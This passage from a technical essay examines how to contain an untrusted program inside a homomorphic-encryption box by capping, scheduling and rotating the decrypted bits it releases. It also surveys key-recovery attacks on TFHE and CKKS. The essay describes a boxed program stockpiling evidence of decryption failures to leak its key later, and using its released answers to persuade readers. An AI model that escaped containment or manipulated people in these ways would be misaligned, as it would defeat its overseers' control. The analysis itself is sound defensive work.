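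At 128-bit security, an attacker who does T units of work finds the key with probability at most about T/2¹²⁸. After B = 40 bits are released, this limit rises to T/2⁸⁸, or about one in 270 million for T = 2⁶⁰. Finding the key with certainty could then take as little as 2⁸⁸ units of work, which a machine doing 10¹⁸ units per second would finish in about ten years. The key holder can start with 192-bit parameters instead, which leave 152 bits of security after the same release. These figures are worst cases, since released bits that don't depend on the key don't help the attacker.

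B has to include everything an outsider can distinguish. Suppose a round can end in "yes", "no" or a refusal, and the result can arrive at three distinguishable times. That makes nine observations, or 3.17 bits per round, so a 40-bit cap lasts 12 rounds instead of 40. Power consumption, radiation, temperature and sound can also carry information about the key, and the key holder has no reliable way to count those bits.

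The cap protects the key better than it protects individual messages. Suppose someone hides a one-bit message by XORing it with a secret random bit. An attacker guesses the message correctly half the time, but if the secret bit leaks, the attacker is right every time. The success rate has only doubled, as the bound allows, yet the message is no longer secret. According to Hazay and colleagues, public-key encryption does tolerate small leakage, though the proof is subtler. Their basic definition also assumes that the leakage comes before the attacker sees the ciphertext under attack. In the attack with AND and OR gates, the bit is released afterwards, and that one bit is enough to reveal an encrypted message.

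Some schemes tolerate much more leakage by using a larger key. The simplest construction by Hazay and colleagues works with any public-key encryption, but the key holder must store roughly one decryption key for every bit of leakage. They did not design it for computing on ciphertexts.

### Why one bit per round is not enough

Releasing only one bit per round doesn't limit total key leakage unless the number of rounds is also capped. At 128-bit security, the guessing bound becomes useless after 128 one-bit releases. A TFHE key typically has fewer than 1,024 bits, so about a thousand one-bit answers could in principle reveal the whole key.

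The threshold search works with this kind of answer because the attacker only needs to know whether each sum still decrypts to 0. Checri and colleagues ran it against basic LWE encryption with 636 key entries and one-bit messages. They needed 5,358 encryptions and 150,437 answers, or about 28 answers per encryption. At one release per minute, the attack would take 104 days.

A limit of 1,000 releases would stop this search, because the attacker could examine only about 36 ciphertexts. It would not stop a dishonest evaluator who alters ciphertexts, since one such attack on TFHE recovers a 630-bit key from only 630 answers. A cap between 40 and 1,000 released bits may therefore block particular attacks, but security has to come from another protection.

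### A new key after k releases

Li and Micciancio mention applications that choose a new key after every k computations. This rule stops attacks that accumulate evidence about one key, such as the threshold search, the averaging attack on HElib and the attack on TFHE that needs about 256 bootstrapping failures. It does not stop the subtraction attack on CKKS or the doubling attack on BFV, which can succeed at the first release. The rule also needs a proof that the scheme is secure for k releases, because a scheme can be safe for q releases and fail at q + 1.

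Changing keys doesn't reduce the flooding noise needed to protect the whole run. Li and colleagues bound the advantage of an attacker with unlimited computing power by q/2 times the KL divergence for a single answer. The attacker succeeds by noticing a difference in any answer under any key, so q must count the answers under all the keys. Suppose the key holder adds only enough noise for 10 releases instead of 1,000, and changes keys 99 times to cover the full run. Each result keeps 3.3 more bits of precision, but the bound on the attacker's total advantage is 100 times higher.

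In theory, regular key updates can protect a scheme even if information about the key never stops leaking. Brakerski, Kalai and colleagues constructed public-key encryption and digital signatures with this protection in *Overcoming the Hole in the Bucket*. A box that changes its public key must also move its encrypted memory to the new key.

### Moving the memory

The key holder can let the evaluator do the work by publishing the old key, encrypted under the new one. Take the ciphertext from the first example, ((417, 268), 577), with the key (2, 5). To decrypt it, the key holder would compute 577 − 417·2 − 268·5. The evaluator can compute the same expression under the new encryption, but multiplying by 417 and 268 would also multiply the noise by those numbers. The key holder therefore publishes encryptions of 2, 20, 200, 5, 50 and 500. The evaluator uses the digits of 417 and 268 instead:

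577 − (4·200 + 1·20 + 7·2) − (2·500 + 6·50 + 8·5) = 403 (mod 1000).

The result is an encryption of 4 under the new key. If each published encryption has noise of at most 1, the transfer adds at most 4 + 1 + 7 + 2 + 6 + 8 = 28 to the noise. Without splitting into digits, it could add 685. A scheme with bootstrapping can do the transfer and remove the old noise in one step, using a bootstrapping key that contains the old secret key encrypted under the new one.

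The disadvantage is that anyone who obtains the newest key can decrypt the previous one, then the one before it, and so on back to the first round.

A second method avoids the chain and changes the key without anyone seeing the decrypted result. Checri and colleagues describe it for a group of key holders, but one person can use it too. Let the new key be (3, 1). The key holder multiplies the ciphertext's a by the difference between the keys, (−1, 4), to get 655, then adds noise of 2 and sends 657 to the evaluator. The evaluator subtracts 657 from 577 and gets 920 modulo 1000. The new ciphertext, ((417, 268), 920), decrypts to 401 under the new key, which rounds to 4.

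The key holder has to do this for every ciphertext in the program's memory and check that each one was generated honestly. If the evaluator submits a = (900, 0), the answer is 900·(−1), or 100 modulo 1000, plus noise. The evaluator can then work out the difference between the first entries of the two keys. Even for honestly generated ciphertexts, the noise must be as large as in joint decryption, which is the same calculation with the new key set to zero.

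The key holder could also decrypt the memory and encrypt it again under a new key. This removes every trace of the old key, and a malformed ciphertext gains the evaluator nothing until a later release. But the program's whole unchecked memory would then be readable on the key holder's machine, which Christiano's box is meant to prevent.

None of these methods resets the count of released bits for the old key. A program that detects a bootstrapping failure in round 10 can store the details and report them in round 900, when the box has a different key. If an attacker has kept the old ciphertexts, the report is still useful. The cap for the first key must therefore cover all later releases too, unless the key holder erases the program's memory and starts it afresh with each new key. (This follows from the guessing argument and is not a published result.)

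### Keeping the transcript from people who see results

Every passive attack on the key needs the numbers in a ciphertext and some information about its decrypted value. The key holder can keep these apart by showing results only to readers who have no access to the transcript, which excludes the evaluator's staff. This rule blocks even the subtraction attack on unprotected CKKS.

Readers write the inputs for the next round, so they could keep copies of the ciphertexts they send. If evaluation uses no fresh randomness, they could recompute the other ciphertexts from those copies and the program's original ciphertexts. The inputs should therefore be encrypted on a machine that doesn't return the ciphertext or the random numbers to the reader.

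The main drawback is that nobody can investigate a strange result by comparing it with the evaluator's logs. Engineers have to look for faults in a separate test system with its own key and no secret data. Limiting which library functions staff can call does not replace this separation. According to the abstract of a talk in Université de Rennes' *Séminaire de Cryptographie*, the speaker and colleagues recovered keys through the ordinary public interfaces of TFHE-rs and OpenFHE.

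Separation depends on people and record-keeping, so one person with access to both sides can undo it. It can also fail years later if someone steals an archived transcript and compares it with the published results. The evaluator should therefore overwrite ciphertexts that the program no longer needs, and the key holder should delete each result's ciphertext after decrypting it.

The evaluator may also infer results from how people act after seeing them. Checri and colleagues point out that a client's behaviour may reveal decryption errors. If readers send a long input after "yes" and a short one after "no", the evaluator can infer the answer from the ciphertext's size. Fixed-length inputs prevent this.

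### Releasing approved or rounded values

A key holder who has a list of permitted answers can release the entry that matches the decrypted value instead of the value itself, which keeps the noise secret. The list also limits what a dishonest evaluator can learn. If the only permitted answers are "yes" and "no", a malformed ciphertext that contains the whole key reveals at most one bit of it.

Many CKKS applications need numbers instead of a short list, and for those the key holder can round the results. Nürnberger and colleagues give an exact rule for noise of at most E, which is to round to multiples of the smallest power of two that is at least 2E. For E = 3, the step is 8. A correct result of 40 with noise −3 gives 37, which rounds back to 40. Correct results near a rounding boundary would still reveal something about the noise, so the computation must produce only multiples of 8.

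Under this condition, Nürnberger and colleagues prove that an attacker's advantage after q releases is at most its IND-CPA advantage plus

1 − δ^q,

where δ is the probability that the noise in one release stays within the bound. The bound is a multiple of the noise's standard deviation. For a target of 2⁻¹²⁸, the multiple is 14 for a single release and 15 for 32,768 releases. The additional releases therefore cost about a tenth of a bit of precision, compared with 7.5 bits for flooding.

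In one of the paper's examples, the evaluator computes 2x² − 1 twelve times in succession. Adding security for 32,768 releases while keeping the original 20 bits of precision required raising the scaling factor Δ from 2⁴⁵ to 2⁵².

An untrusted program makes these conditions hard to meet. The noise bound comes from an average-case estimate. Nürnberger and colleagues report that the accompanying software handles dependent inputs correctly, which should rule out the attack by Guo and colleagues. But the software must be able to identify which inputs are dependent, and a boxed program can select the same memory cell twice without anyone outside the encryption noticing. It is also unknown which computations always produce results on the required grid. Nürnberger and colleagues conjecture that suitable scaling can make any computation do so.

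The key holder can use flooding instead. With N = 2¹⁵ and noise 2⁴⁶ times the worst-case bound, flooding adds at most one in 25 billion to the attacker's chance of winning over 1,000 releases, according to the bound in *Verified Pythagorean Composition for Adaptive Cryptographic Games*.

### A fixed schedule without visible reruns

Reaction attacks work because the client asks for another run when a result is wrong. The key holder can prevent this by fixing the number of steps, the time of each release and the number of runs in advance. If a check fails or a machine breaks down, the key holder releases a default answer, such as "no", at the usual time.

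A fixed schedule also closes the timing channel. If outsiders could tell which minute of an hour a result arrived in, each round would reveal up to 5.9 additional bits, or about 5,900 bits over 1,000 rounds. Ending the run early still reveals information, but at most ten bits in total, because there are only about 1,000 possible stopping points.

The drawback is that every round takes as long as the slowest permitted one, and readers sometimes get a wrong answer without knowing it. The evaluator can reduce these errors by always running the computation three times and taking the majority of the results under encryption. With 10⁹ bootstrappings per round and a failure probability of 2⁻⁴⁰ each, a single run goes wrong with probability up to 0.0009. The probability that at least two of three independent runs go wrong is about 0.0000025. The evaluator also has to take the majority of the three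 memories before the next round, or an old error will persist.

The three runs need fresh randomness, because repeating the same steps on the same ciphertexts would reproduce the same failure. Smart makes the general point in *Randomization in FHE and TFHE* that a scheme needs good randomization for correctness as well as secrecy.

With a fixed schedule, readers can still react to a wrong answer in other ways. If they repeat the question in the next round, the evaluator may recognize the repetition from the program's public inputs or from their timing.

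### How many failures to expect

The expected number of bootstrapping failures is the failure probability multiplied by the number of bootstrappings:

| Failure probability | 10¹⁰ bootstrappings | 10¹² | 10¹⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2⁻⁴⁰ | 0.009 | 0.9 | about 900 |
| 2⁻⁶⁴ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 2⁻¹²⁸ | 3 × 10⁻²⁹ | 3 × 10⁻²⁷ | 3 × 10⁻²⁴ |

The first row corresponds to the old TFHE-rs default. In July 2025, Zama documented defaults of 2⁻¹²⁸ for CPUs and 2⁻⁶⁴ for GPUs, so the same program could have either of the last two budgets depending on which it ran on.

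If each bootstrapping fails with probability 2⁻⁴⁰, a computation of 10¹⁰ bootstrappings will probably finish without a failure, but one of 10¹⁵ will have more than three times as many failures as the key-recovery attack on TFHE needs. At a failure probability of 2⁻¹²⁸, even the longer computation is practically certain to have none.

A failure helps an attacker only if it changes a released result. Many failures don't, for instance because a later gate combines the wrong bit with 0 by AND. For key recovery, the attacker must also find out which bootstrapping failed, since only that ciphertext has the relevant rounding errors. (The attack on a single encrypted message only requires a visible failure.)

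An outsider using the halving search needs about 30 additional answers to locate a failure among a billion bootstrappings. A cooperating program could do some of this work inside the encryption by computing everything twice, comparing the results, and reporting where they differed. Identifying one bootstrapping among 10¹² takes about 40 bits, so 1,000 released bits could identify at most about 25 failures.

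With 25 failures, the averaging method described earlier would misread about one key bit in six. That is not enough to read off the key, but it would make the remaining search easier. The cap on released bits therefore reduces the damage from a poor failure rate without making that rate acceptable. (The estimate of 25 is a deduction, and a program that can address only whole instructions would do worse.)

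### A protocol for 1,000 rounds

These rules can be combined with an exact scheme that works on single bits and bootstraps after every gate. The box in this example has about a million bits of memory and a fixed interpreter that uses 10⁹ bootstrappings per round, including the checker. Zama's default parameters for TFHE-rs would fit; they give at least 128-bit security and a failure probability of at most 2⁻¹²⁸.

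Before the first round, the key holder publishes the circuit, the number of rounds and the release times. Two evaluators in separate organisations receive the encrypted program. They use the same software and hardware and the same public random seeds, so their ciphertexts should be identical. Each round then takes one hour:

1. A reader writes an input of fixed length. A separate machine encrypts it, adds a fresh encryption of 0, sends the ciphertext to both evaluators and deletes its own copy.
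2. Both evaluators run the interpreter and the checker, and send the key holder a ciphertext of one bit.
3. The key holder compares the two ciphertexts. If they are identical, the key holder decrypts one of them. Otherwise the answer is "no".
4. The key holder releases "yes" or "no" to the readers at the end of the hour and deletes the ciphertexts. The evaluators don't learn the answer, and nobody repeats a round.

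After every 100 rounds, the key holder creates a new key and publishes the old key encrypted under the new one. The evaluators move the memory to the new key by bootstrapping and erase the old ciphertexts. After round 1,000, everyone deletes what they still have.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Duration | 1,000 hours, or about 42 days |
| Released bits | 1,000 |
| Keys | 10, with 100 releases each |
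| Bootstrappings | 10¹², plus about 10⁷ for the key changes |
| Probability of any failure | At most 3 × 10⁻²⁷, or about 2⁻⁸⁸ |
| Processor cores | At least 2,800 per evaluator, at 0.01 seconds per bootstrapping |

As long as no failure occurs, every released bit equals the correct answer, and the equivalence between IND-CPA and IND-CPA-D applies. The 1,000 answers therefore reveal nothing about the key, even to someone with the whole transcript. In the proof, the attacker's advantages against the ten keys add up, which reduces the proven security by a little over three bits.

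The remaining rules matter if the failure estimate is wrong. If the true failure probability were 2⁻³⁰, the run would have about 930 failures, but only about 93 under each key, well below the 256 that the known attack needs. The program could report only a few of them in 1,000 bits, and the readers wouldn't have the ciphertexts.

Comparing two evaluators' results takes much less computation than a cryptographic proof of correct evaluation. It also catches hardware faults, which are far more likely than a 2⁻⁸⁸ probability and could produce a malformed ciphertext. But it works only if at least one evaluator is honest and their machines produce exactly the same numbers.

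The protocol has several other assumptions:

- The encryption must be secure even though the evaluation key contains encryptions of functions of the secret key.
- The failure probability must hold for every input and memory state the program can reach, and for the hardware the evaluators actually use.
- The interpreter must keep all evaluation keys, including the encrypted old keys, out of the program's memory.
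- The key holder must follow the rules, and the key holder's machine must not leak the key through timing or radiation.
- The newest key must stay secret, because it opens all the earlier ones.

These release rules do not limit what readers do with the answers. A thousand bits can encode about 125 characters of text, which a harmful program could use to persuade someone.

The larger obstacle is speed. If an instruction takes about a million bootstrappings, the box executes a thousand instructions per round and a million in 42 days. An ordinary processor executes a million instructions in about a millisecond.

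A key holder who doesn't trust the failure estimate at all can replace the single long run with 25 runs of 40 rounds. Each run has an independent key and a fresh copy of the program, and no encrypted memory passes between runs. Information from earlier runs can then reach the program only through the answers that readers include in its inputs. In return, the guessing bound applies to each key with B = 40, regardless of the noise and even if both evaluators cheat. Each key keeps at least 88 bits of security, or about 83 bits against an attacker who needs only one of the 25 keys.
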